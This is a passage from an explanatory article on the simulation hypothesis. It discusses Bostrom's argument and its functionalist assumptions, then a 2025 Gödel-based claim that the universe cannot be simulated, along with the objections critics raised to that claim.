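- Almost none of those that do are interested in simulating their ancestors.
- We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

He did not conclude that we are simulated, and suggested dividing one's belief roughly evenly among the three.

The argument assumes computational functionalism, as Bostrom acknowledged. If running the right program doesn't produce experience, simulated people have none, and anyone who has experiences can be sure they aren't one of them, however many simulations exist. So nobody should be more confident that they live in such a simulation than that functionalism is true. *Universe creation on a computer* rejects the argument at this point, holding that a simulation is only a process in a computer's parts and that nobody can be inside it. Bostrom also assumed that, without other evidence, we should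 reason as if we were picked at random from everyone with experiences like ours.

The idea that we live in a simulation doesn't support digital physics, because the simulators' own world could be continuous and they needn't calculate every particle in ours. Bostrom estimated that simulating every human mind in history would take 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations, a tiny fraction of the 10¹²⁰ needed for the whole universe under Lloyd's limit. Simulators who took such shortcuts might not use a grid, so the cosmic-ray test could miss them. Aaronson says he doesn't care about shortcuts if they have no observable effects, and that if they do, somebody should say what the effects are.

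### An attempted disproof

In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) argue that the universe is "definitely not a simulation". They begin with a future theory of quantum gravity, written as a finite list of axioms from which everything else follows by calculation. Gödel's theorem would apply to such a theory, so some true statements would be unprovable in it. They take some of these statements to describe physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole. They conclude that the world depends on "non-algorithmic understanding", which they say no computer can reproduce.

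Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, objects that the argument against a simulated universe rests on a confusion between proving things about a system and running it. Rule 110, a cellular automaton, illustrates his point. No general method can decide, for every starting row, whether a given pattern will ever appear, but the automaton can run without an answer because each step only requires working out the next row. A commenter in the forum thread *Universe can't be a simulation?* (2025) similarly notes that the argument would apply to Conway's Game of Life, another cellular automaton, which computers simulate easily.

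Faizal and colleagues also cite the proof that no general method can decide whether a quantum material has an energy gap, meaning a minimum energy needed to disturb it from its lowest state. But this proof concerns infinitely large materials. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, quoted in Skeptophilia's *The incomplete algorithm* (2025), replies that nobody has measured a provably uncomputable quantity. In her view, assuming that such quantities exist in nature amounts to assuming that we don't live in a simulation.

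Faizal and colleagues rely on Lucas and Penrose's argument that people can grasp truths beyond any computation, but most logicians reject that argument. Even if Faizal and colleagues were right about physics, they would have ruled out only simulators with computers like ours. Aaronson had already pointed out that simulators in another universe might have machines that can solve problems no Turing machine can.
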